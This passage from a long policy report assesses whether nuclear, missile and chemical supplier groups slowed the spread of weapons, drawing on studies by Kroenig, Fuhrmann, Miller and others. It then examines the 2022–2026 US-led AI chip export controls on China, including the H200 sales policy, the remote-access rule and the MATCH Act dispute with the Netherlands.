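Israel provides the clearest evidence of motive. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Arab states would seek Soviet protection or their own bombs, and that other countries would refuse to join the new NPT. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the weapons secret. Bell and colleagues likewise describe deals to keep the Israeli, South African and Pakistani arsenals secret as one of the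 tools of American policy.

The pattern fits all 13 cases, but the test is fairly easy to pass because "publicising" includes quiet talks with other governments and authorised leaks. Washington handled South Korea this way. Protecting friends could also explain the pattern. Carnegie and Carson answer that India and Iraq were not American allies. That is a good reply for those two countries, but it works less well for Pakistan, because American law would have required sanctions if Washington had admitted what it knew, and Washington wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

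Secrecy can also undermine the rules it is meant to protect. Once other countries learn that the United States sometimes hides violations, its silence no longer reassures them. In the example, a country that comes to think its neighbour more likely than not has a secret programme will arm, even if the neighbour has none. An independent inspectorate would reduce this problem because it has less freedom to keep quiet about violations. The supplier groups have no inspectorate, and their members depend on what a few national intelligence agencies choose to share.

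### Whom states punish, and whether violations spread

Jeffrey Kaplow's statistical study *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* supports the idea that violations encourage more violations. It covers NPT members without recognised nuclear weapons from 1968 to 2010 and measures the treaty's record by the change over three years in the number of members seeking a bomb. In Kaplow's main estimates, each additional violator roughly doubled the odds that a given member had a weapons programme. The effect appeared only once at least a quarter of members had accepted full inspections. A clean record is not reassuring when inspections are weak, because they would not be expected to catch cheating.

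These results rest on only nine violators, the members that sought weapons while in the treaty. The measure also includes secret programmes that other governments may not have known about at the time, and it appears to count the country whose behaviour it is meant to predict, which would build in part of the correlation. Japan's history is more direct evidence, and *Compliance* (Kaplow 2022) uses it to support the argument. In the 1970s Japanese officials warned the United States that more nuclear tests by India or others could lead Japan to want its own bomb. In 1994–95, a much better period for the treaty, a Japanese defence study concluded that Japan should not acquire nuclear weapons, partly because doing so would damage the NPT.

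Governments also punish violations unevenly. In *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, Kaplow compared how states treated countries with nuclear weapons or weapons programmes between 1957 and 2001. He scored each of these countries by its membership of 22 agreements on nuclear security and non-proliferation. Among pairs of countries where sanctions were a real possibility, moving from a low score to a high one cut the chance of threatened or actual sanctions by about nine percentage points. Kaplow argues that a country with many such commitments looks easier to persuade and less dangerous if persuasion fails.

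Membership of the NPT itself had the opposite effect, raising the odds of sanctions at least fourfold, other things equal. This is consistent with states being angrier about a broken promise than about a refusal to make one. States were also less likely to punish countries that voted with them at the United Nations. These results all concern countries seeking weapons, so they are only indirect evidence of how supplier groups treat members that sell to those countries. But supplier groups have the same discretion over punishment, and none of the governments in the main cases of defection faced a serious penalty.

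### What a binding treaty could fix

Some of these failures came from the groups' informality. When Germany ignored Rabta, no other member had a right to demand an investigation. Belgium was free not to control goods in transit. Countries outside the groups had some treaty duties, such as those on nuclear supplies under the NPT and on listed chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no general duty to control dual-use exports until 2004. A treaty could set minimum penalties, require transit controls and give an independent body the power to investigate.

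The Chemical Weapons Convention has an executive council that could settle disputes about what the treaty's rules mean. The treaty requires end-use certificates for certain exports to countries outside it. Some members accepted a certificate from the buyer, but Germany insisted on one from the buyer's government, and German chemical companies complained of lost business. Kelle reports that the council asked for a legal opinion and ruled in January 1998 that the certificate must come from a government. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has never made a comparable ruling on China's old agreements with Pakistan.

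Governments can neglect binding duties too. The NPT gives its members 18 months to bring an inspection agreement into force, but the average delay has been nearly ten years. As late as 1995, only 55% of members had one.

Other gaps would remain under any treaty that relied on a control list. Officials have to recognise the listed item, which can be hard. In 1986 a Belgian company's sale of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, to Iraq became public. A member of the European Parliament asked whether Belgium controlled such chemicals, and the economics minister replied that "T.D.G." stood for tertiary diglycol, which wasn't on the list. Thiodiglycol had been on it for almost two years. Belgium later added customs codes, which solved the naming problem but didn't show how a buyer would use a chemical. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that in early 1989, at the height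 of the Rabta scandal, West German officials held 17 containers of a chemical bound for Libya for a month and then released them. *Der Spiegel* reported that the chemical was vital for decontaminating areas after a gas attack.

A buyer can also lie about the destination, resell the goods after a lawful delivery or order parts too simple to be on a control list. Better-staffed customs services and checks after delivery would catch more of these evasions, and governments can pay for both without a treaty. Knowledge is harder to control. Once Khan had the centrifuge designs, his associates could have the parts made in any capable machine shop they found, and control lists could stop them only where they needed something few companies could make.

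## Whether supply restrictions slowed the spread of weapons

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Only nine countries had acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, and North Korea tested its first in 2006. The Nuclear Suppliers Group may have helped keep the number down, but its survival for half a century doesn't prove that it did, because a group can keep meeting while buyers get what they want from other suppliers.

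### Why the effect is hard to measure

Exporters that are already cautious are more likely to join a supplier group, so comparing the exports of members and non-members would overstate the group's effect. Argentina, for example, joined the missile regime only after giving up its own large missile.

Other causes were at work in the same years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules in 1992, the year France and China joined the NPT and shortly after the Soviet Union broke up. Gheorghe's theory of great-power control over the nuclear market and Coe and Vaynman's account of superpower collusion could each explain much of the decline. Separating these causes is harder still because suppliers keep their refusals confidential. Even a complete list of refusals wouldn't show whether the buyers gave up or found other suppliers.

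A simple formula shows what a researcher would need to know. Suppose N countries want a weapon. Without controls a share q₀ of them would get outside help, and with controls a smaller share q₁ does. A country that gets help succeeds with probability a, and a country that gets none succeeds with probability b. Controls then reduce the expected number of successes by

N × (q₀ − q₁) × (a − b)

In an invented example, 10 countries want a weapon, and controls cut the share that gets help from 60% to 30%. If 40% of the countries with help succeed, but only 10% of the others do, the expected number of successes falls from 2.8 to 1.9. The main statistical studies have concentrated on how much help raises a country's chance of success. They do not estimate how much the supplier groups changed the share of countries that got help.

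### What sensitive help did for a weapons programme

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, used yearly data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 to test whether foreign help made a country more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He counted only "sensitive" help, meaning help designing or building a weapon, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or help with enrichment or reprocessing plants that could produce such material. Each case had to appear in at least two sources. Twelve countries qualified as recipients.

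This kind of help can save a country years of trial and error. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational. Iraq had little such help. Between 1981 and 1991 it failed to produce highly enriched uranium by several methods, including centrifuges and lasers, before settling on electromagnetic separation.

Kroenig found that sensitive nuclear help raised a country's risk of acquiring the bomb in a given year about eightfold, after allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors. That comparison includes many countries that never wanted the bomb. Among the 18 that had weapons programmes, help raised the risk about fourfold. When he matched recipients with similar countries that had received no help, he found that help raised the risk more than 13-fold.

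All these estimates are imprecise. Kroenig's published standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 2 to 28 for the main estimate and 1.1 to 17 for countries with programmes. Only three recipients (China, Israel and Pakistan) had acquired weapons by 2000. The finding held when any one of them was removed, but each of those tests still relied on the other two. Suppliers may also have picked countries that were especially determined, and matching on wealth or alliances can't fully correct for that.

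Some of the classifications are debatable too. Kroenig presents Egypt as a country that suppliers repeatedly turned away, but he also lists it as a recipient of French reprocessing help in 1980. He leaves India off the list because he does not count research reactors as sensitive help, although a Canadian research reactor produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test.

Sorting the recipients by date gives some indirect evidence about the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

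| First sensitive help | Recipients | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1976 | China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq | Soviet Union, France, China, Italy |
| 1979–1980 | Brazil, Egypt | West Germany, France |
| 1984–1997 | Iran, Algeria, Libya, North Korea | China, Pakistan |

Two of the group's members still began giving sensitive help to new recipients in the two years after it published its guidelines. After 1980, every new recipient on the list got its help from China or Pakistan, which were not members at the time. We would expect this pattern if the group restrained its members but could not restrain outsiders. However, American pressure on the same members would have produced the same pattern, and the group was inactive for the first decade of that period.

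Choi (2012), in *Nuclear Supply Dynamics*, counts about 27 countries that tried to obtain enrichment or reprocessing technology, nearly 80% of which imported at least the core components. That figure is higher than Kroenig's partly because buying components is easier than getting a foreign government to help build a plant. It covers decades when controls were weak or absent, so it isn't the failure rate of the present rules.

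Kroenig's results also suggest a limit to what suppliers can do. Countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the risk of acquiring the bomb that less industrial countries had. That effect is much larger than the one he found for foreign help, and export controls on nuclear goods do little to stop a country from industrialising.

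### Whether civilian reactors lead to bombs

The Nuclear Suppliers Group allows reactor sales under inspection because it assumes they are much less dangerous than sales of enrichment plants. Fuhrmann (2009) challenges that assumption in *Spreading Temptation*. Using his data on civilian nuclear agreements, he found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. He reported that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, and concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

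Miller came to a different conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that reactors made little difference to whether countries started weapons programmes. In data from 1954 to 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting one in a given year, compared with 0.25% for countries without. When he also counted reactors under construction, the chance was higher for countries with a reactor, at 0.51% compared with 0.20%, but most of that difference disappeared once he controlled for wealth and industry. Having an energy programme also made little difference to whether countries that sought the bomb acquired it. Four of the nine with an energy programme did, as did three of the eight without one.

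Fuhrmann counted agreements, including those for research and training, while Miller counted power reactors in operation or under construction. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Nuclear knowledge in general could therefore make a weapons programme more likely even if power stations don't. Miller regards the link between nuclear knowledge and weapons as close to a tautology, since nobody can build a bomb without some nuclear knowledge.

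Miller's finding is weaker evidence of safety than the percentages suggest. The 0.17% comes from a single case, Argentina, in 592 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). If working reactors doubled the risk, to 0.5% a year, there would still be about a 20% chance of seeing one case or none in a sample of that size. Miller acknowledges the problem of small numbers, but points out that most of his estimates were small and negative, while the usual view predicts a large positive effect.

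His explanation is that nuclear energy programmes attract attention and create dependence. He examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking the bomb. Analysts underestimated progress 15% of the time when the country had a reactor built or under construction, and 52% of the time when it had none. They also overestimated progress nearly half the time when a reactor was present, so the intelligence was not necessarily more accurate in those cases. The United States imposed sanctions in 29% of the years in which a country had both a weapons programme and an energy programme, against 9% of the years in which it had only a weapons programme.

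Sweden is his best example of dependence. It first planned to generate electricity and make plutonium for weapons as a by-product, but its reactors used American heavy water, and diverting the reactors to military work would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Sweden later found it cheaper to build reactors that ran on enriched uranium, which it would have to buy from the United States. Washington kept the price low partly to encourage such choices. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but by then a weapons programme would have put its power supply at risk.

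The same arrangement did not restrain South Africa, India and Pakistan, which used their energy programmes to justify plants that later produced material for bombs. Kroenig found this kind of plant dangerous, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group now restricts it most tightly. Together, the studies support the group's distinction between power reactors and enrichment or reprocessing plants better than they support an embargo on all nuclear trade.

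### Threats that worked before a programme began

*Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile from the mid-2010s, reports that nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple had begun one since. Miller attributes much of the decline to the American sanctions laws of the late 1970s. Many other things changed in those years, so the timing alone proves little. His stronger evidence is that countries that depended more on the United States for trade and security were less likely to start a programme. Most of the countries that went ahead were isolated and had little to lose.

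Taiwan shows how the threat could work through nuclear supply. Most officials at a 1977 meeting said Taiwan had to accept American demands, because nuclear power would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Washington also threatened Taiwan's military protection and aid, so fuel was only part of the pressure. But the United States could not have used fuel as leverage over a country that had never been allowed to buy reactors.

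Reviewers of Miller's later book, in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, broadly accepted that American sanctions had limited proliferation. That effect comes mainly from American laws and economic weight, and only indirectly from the supplier groups, which make it harder for a sanctioned country to replace American goods with French or Japanese ones. Miller (2019) recommended prompt and meaningful relief for governments that agree to a bargain, so that sanctions stay useful.

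### Centrifuges without foreign suppliers

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that technology controls have already lost much of their power. The basic gas centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and he believes nearly every state could now build one without foreign help or controlled materials. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports that 13 of the twenty developed enrichment without outside help. Centrifuge plants are also easy to hide, so a government that builds its own may escape both export controls and detection.

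By contrast, *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* says that the countries that have caused most concern, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on foreign purchases. This doesn't refute Kemp, since a country may import a machine because that is faster, even if its engineers could eventually have built a cruder one. But a delay of several years can matter a great deal, because it gives time for a government to fall, a rivalry to ease or inspectors to find the plant. Jenkins takes Kemp's argument seriously but still thinks that controls made the work slower and harder and limited the machines' performance.

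### Condor II and the missiles that continued

The missile regime's best-known success involved the Condor II, a solid-fuel missile that Argentina developed with Egypt in the 1980s, using Iraqi money. The designers wanted it to carry about 500 kilograms for about 1,000 kilometres. Argentina had little experience with missiles of that size, so it relied on a network of European companies for engineers, guidance equipment and production machinery.

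After the G7 governments announced the MTCR in 1987, the United States pressed its European partners to stop their companies from taking part in the Condor II missile project. In 1988 American customs agents stopped an Egyptian attempt to smuggle carbon materials for missiles out of the United States. Egypt withdrew from the project the next year. Argentina's government, under President Carlos Menem, cancelled the missile in the early 1990s, and the country joined the MTCR in 1993.

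Losing the European suppliers hurt the project badly, and export controls made the missile slower and more expensive to finish. But the government also had other reasons to abandon it. Argentina was in an economic crisis, Iraq had stopped funding the project, and Menem wanted good relations with Washington and firmer civilian control of the armed forces. A government determined to have the missile might have carried on despite the export controls.

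North Korea continued to develop missiles. It obtained Soviet-designed Scuds from Egypt around 1980, copied them and was testing its own versions by 1984. It then enlarged the design into the Nodong, which can reach Japan, and in 2017 it tested missiles with intercontinental range. Iran bought Scuds from North Korea during its war with Iraq and later based its Shahab-3 missile on the Nodong. By 2008 Iran was testing the Sejjil, a solid-fuel missile it had developed largely at home.

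The location of the suppliers explains much of the contrast with Argentina. The Condor's suppliers were mainly in countries that belonged to the MTCR or were close to its members, and Washington could press their governments. North Korea and Iran could trade with each other outside the regime. They also began with an old liquid-fuel design, which needed fewer advanced imports, and neither had much of a relationship with the United States to lose.

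Dinshaw Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003), a country-by-country study, found that the missile control regime had helped to stop or delay several programmes but could not contain proliferation by itself. In *Beyond Nonproliferation* (2001), Ellis thought that traditional controls sometimes slowed weapons development or made it more expensive, but had little effect on trade by what he called secondary suppliers, chiefly Russia, China and North Korea. Braun and Chyba's *Proliferation Rings* (2004) described how countries that had acquired nuclear or missile technology were secretly exchanging it among themselves. Each new producer outside the regime therefore weakens the controls on later buyers.

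In 2002 governments tried to widen the effort with the Hague Code of Conduct, a political declaration on ballistic missiles. Its commitments are less demanding than the MTCR's, and many more countries have joined it. According to *Limiting the proliferation of WMD means of delivery* (2022), it is still seen, like the MTCR, as a tool of countries that already have missiles.

### The thin record on chemical and biological weapons

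There are no data comparable to Kroenig's or Miller's for chemical and biological programmes. These programmes are easier to hide than a reactor or a missile test, and governments disagree about which countries had them. The evidence on the Australia Group's effect therefore consists mostly of individual cases, which support different conclusions.

Syria is the worst case for the Australia Group, the chemical supplier group. In 2013, after the group had coordinated export controls for 28 years, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons agents and ingredients. Without the controls, Syria might have built up even more, or done so sooner, but nobody can say by how much.

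Iraq's biological weapons programme is a rare example of the effect of a single export refusal, which probably limited the scale of production without stopping it. In 1988 Iraq ordered three large fermenters from a Swiss company for its weapons plant at Al Hakam, but the company did not get an export licence. Iraq then moved smaller fermenters there from a veterinary vaccine laboratory and used the plant to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin. The refusal came before the Australia Group covered biological weapons, so it shows what national licensing could do without common rules.

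Export controls do little to stop buyers who can get what they need in their own country. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, bought most of its chemicals inside Japan, a founding member of the Australia Group. The Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectors are a large part of why state chemical weapons programmes have declined since the 1980s. The Australia Group may have contributed, but there is no good way to separate its effect from theirs.

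### What buyers built instead

Refusing to supply technology has rarely ended a programme by itself. The South Korean, Taiwanese and Condor II missile programmes were abandoned when refusal was combined with American pressure or a shortage of money. Refusal more often caused delay, sometimes for many years. After Russia agreed in 1993 to withhold its rocket-engine technology, India developed its own version and first reached orbit with it in January 2014, about twenty years later. That delay did little for missile control, because the engine's extremely cold fuel makes it a poor choice for a weapon that must be ready to launch.

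Supply restrictions sometimes caused only a short delay. According to the National Security Archive, the American occupation authorities blocked Brazil's attempt to buy gas centrifuges from a West German company in 1954, but Brazil had bought a number of machines within a few years.

Refusals can also reduce suppliers' control, because a buyer denied goods that could have come with inspections may build a substitute that doesn't. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada stopped helping it build reactors. India finished the reactor then under construction in Rajasthan and went on to build more of the same type. The eight power reactors that it keeps outside international inspection are all Indian-built. Argentina announced in 1983 that it had secretly built an uninspected enrichment plant, and its officials said they had begun after the United States cut off their supply of enriched uranium.

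Both countries had wanted nuclear independence for years, so they might have built these things anyway, but later. Daniel Salisbury's chapter in *Atomic Backfires* (edited by Herzog, Arceneaux and Petrovics) treats such unintended consequences as an underappreciated drawback of supply controls. Critics of the AI chip controls make a similar argument about Chinese chipmaking.

No one knows how often a supplier's refusal leads a country to produce the technology itself. Kemp's history shows that many countries developed centrifuges themselves, but not how many did so because a supplier had turned them away. The known cases probably overstate the frequency, because a country that builds its own plant after a refusal eventually attracts attention, while one that gives up may leave no record.

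## The coalition behind today's AI chip controls

Together, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could deny China most of what it needs to buy or make leading AI chips. But they have no supplier group for this purpose and no common control list for AI chips, and none of them has to consult the others before its companies fill an order that another has refused. They coordinate mostly through separate deals with Washington, backed by American laws that apply to goods made in other countries.

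### What each supplier controls and what refusal costs

| Supplier | What it makes | Main controls | What refusal puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, chipmaking tools | AI chips, tools, and many foreign goods made with American technology | Nvidia's and the toolmakers' sales to China |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Licences for ASML's more advanced machines | About a fifth of ASML's expected 2026 sales |
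| Japan | Tools for coating, etching and cleaning chips | Licences for 23 types of tool, added in 2023 | Tokyo Electron's sales to China, about two-fifths of its total in the year to March 2025 |
| South Korea | Fast memory for AI chips | Mainly American rules on memory | Memory sales, and Korean-owned factories in China |
| Taiwan | The most advanced AI chips | Its own licences for sales to Huawei and SMIC, plus American rules | TSMC's orders from Chinese chip designers |

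South Korea and Taiwan have had little choice about much of the chip control regime. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over many goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission for many sales to China, whatever their own governments decide. In December 2024 the United States used this power to restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Samsung and SK Hynix also need American tools for their factories in China. At the end of 2025 the United States replaced their standing permission to import those tools with annual licences.

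Refusing to sell to China costs some suppliers much more than others. *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that ASML made 29.1% of its 2025 sales, about €9.5 billion, to Chinese customers. Nvidia earned about 13% of its revenue in China in the year to January 2025. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company expected no data-centre revenue there. Strong demand elsewhere has partly offset the loss.

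The United States also has more to fear from Chinese military power than the Netherlands does. In the inequality for supplier restraint, the Dutch have a large g and a smaller h, so Washington has had to rely on s.

### How the stated purpose changed

The US government cited China's use of advanced chips for military modernisation and surveillance to justify its October 2022 rules. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

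A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules. Since that November, the licence requirement has depended on where the buyer is headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany therefore needs a licence for chips that a German company can buy without one. The bureau confirmed in May 2026 that this still applies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). "D:5" is the American label for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

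The Dutch and Japanese measures of 2023 avoid naming China. The Dutch regulation requires a licence to export certain chipmaking machines to any destination outside the EU. The Dutch trade minister told parliament in a letter that March that the aims were to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoid strategic dependence and preserve the Dutch technological lead. Japan's trade minister denied having a particular country in mind when Japan added 23 types of chipmaking tool to its export controls. But Japanese exporters could use simpler licences for 42 countries and regions, which did not include China.

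Both measures are worded much like the older groups' target-neutral controls, but they followed months of American pressure to match the October 2022 rules and mainly affected sales to China. The neutral wording probably made them easier to defend to Beijing. It also let the Dutch and Japanese governments keep control of licensing decisions. The Dutch government clearly values that control, and in September 2024 it took over the licensing of two older ASML models that the United States had begun to restrict the year before.

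In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including the four other suppliers, could buy AI chips with few limits, while China and other embargoed countries could buy almost none. Most countries fell in between, including Switzerland, Poland, India and Singapore. These countries faced national caps of roughly 50,000 leading chips each through 2027, though buyers that accepted American security conditions could get more. The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

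Its stated purpose was broader than containing China. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the government wanted to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while supplying buyers that accepted safety and security conditions. It is the closest the United States has come to a chip control based on harm, although a buyer's treatment still depended first on its country.

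The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests at the time from industry and from American partners and allies. Formal repeal came only in November 2026.

### Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration also stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to stay within American limits. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts how the administration reversed that decision three months later. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, this time for a 25% share.

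American rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H20's TPP is under 2,400.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect in January 2026. Officials now consider applications to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 case by case, where they previously started from a presumption of denial. The exporter must certify that:

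- the sales won't delay any American customer's order;
- its shipments of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave the country.

The limit on shipments is fairly loose. If Nvidia sold 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could sell 300,000 to Chinese ones, a third of the combined total. The easier treatment applies only to chips exported from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. The chips therefore have to enter the United States first, and the government collects its 25% as an import tariff.

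Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that chip exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that he had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. China, meanwhile, was restricting purchases through its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August, and that most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside mainland China.

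Supporters of these sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and take customers from Huawei, whereas selling China chipmaking tools would help it become independent. This is a coherent reason to license chips while asking the Dutch to refuse tools. But the policy also lets Washington collect revenue from the Chinese market while asking an ally to give up sales there. If extra computing power helps China's military, as Washington assumed in its 2022 rules, the H200 would provide that help much sooner than a lithography machine would.

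### Smuggling, remote access and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies have also obtained chips they could not buy legally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, including H200s. President Trump announced the legal H200 sales the same day.

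The largest reported case concerns Megaspeed, a company that bought Nvidia chips in deals worth about $12 billion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some of the chips may have gone to China, but nobody has publicly established how many did, if any.

Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company can rent them, for example by training a model over the internet in a Malaysian data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Data centres that were already providing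 such companies with significant computing power have 90 days to get a licence.

Computing power counts as significant above a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. With H200s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold is low, since the largest AI data centres contain hundreds of thousands of chips. It applies to linked sites combined, so operators can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work across them. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which posts or products to show users, are exempt.

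The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to other countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt there if the exporter files reports. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the American licensing system. Singapore was reviewing the rule by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

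The rule is an adversary-based control, even though the bureau justifies it partly by dangers that could come from many developers, including AI that helps to design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Whether a project needs a licence depends on the customer's nationality. A British company could rent 10,000 chips in Kuala Lumpur for a project that would require a licence if a Chinese company ran it.

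### What China can make for itself

Chinese chipmaking determines how long these controls can matter, and public evidence on it is limited. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. By August 2026, Chinese-made chips dominated China's own market, as James reported. Both can be true because American and Chinese restrictions have largely closed that market to Nvidia, so Chinese suppliers can take most of it even if they can't make enough chips to meet demand.

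China still relies on foreign chipmaking tools. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine that had not yet produced working chips. Chinese factories have instead used ASML's older deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, which print coarser patterns and need several passes to make fine ones. The coalition's members now disagree mainly about the sale and servicing of those machines.

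### The MATCH Act and Pax Silica

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The advocacy group FDD Action endorses the bill in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), presenting it as a way to close the gap between American controls and those of allies such as the Netherlands and Japan.

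The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give American officials 60 days to list the tools that China and the other named adversaries cannot make well enough, or in large enough volume to meet 75% of their own demand. The list would have to include all immersion lithography machines. The United States would then ask allied suppliers to refuse these tools to the whole of China, and to stop selling to or servicing certain factories there. Those include any owned by Huawei, SMIC or three other named Chinese companies.

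An ally that had not adopted equivalent controls after 150 days could get one extension of up to 90 days. After that, the United States would impose its own controls on the ally's exports. It would claim authority over any tool with any American content, which would cover almost every advanced machine. The ban on sales to the whole of China would exempt existing foreign-owned factories there, which would protect Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

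The bill's drafters also considered American companies' interests. American toolmakers complain that they lose Chinese orders to Dutch and Japanese competitors with looser rules. The April version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies 240 days but forbids officials to extend the deadline if doing so would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. Reports from late November again give the deadline as 150 days.

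The Netherlands has the most to lose. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. That is close to the company's entire Chinese business, so the loss would probably be smaller. A ban on servicing could also stop machines that Chinese factories already own. If those factories then stopped supplying ordinary chips, ASML's customers elsewhere could suffer.

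On 23 June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to lobby against the bill. While there, he signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led pact launched in December 2025 to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and reduce reliance on China. Its members already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia. The Dutch cabinet hoped that joining would show that it was a reliable partner and convince Congress that existing Dutch restrictions were enough, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The Dutch case shows that a government can accept the aim of depending less on China and still refuse to let the United States set its export rules.

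Joining the pact did not stop the bill. By late November, congressional negotiators were working to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the proposal went "way too far" and that he would ask the US administration not to enforce it if it passed (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position on 30 November, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, 2026, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*).

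The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris two days later and then announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). He had little time. According to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a vote was expected in mid-December, and there was almost no chance of defeating the proposal while it remained tied to the defence budget.

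### Which strains come from naming China

Applying the controls to any buyer that posed a particular danger would ease some of these disputes but not others.

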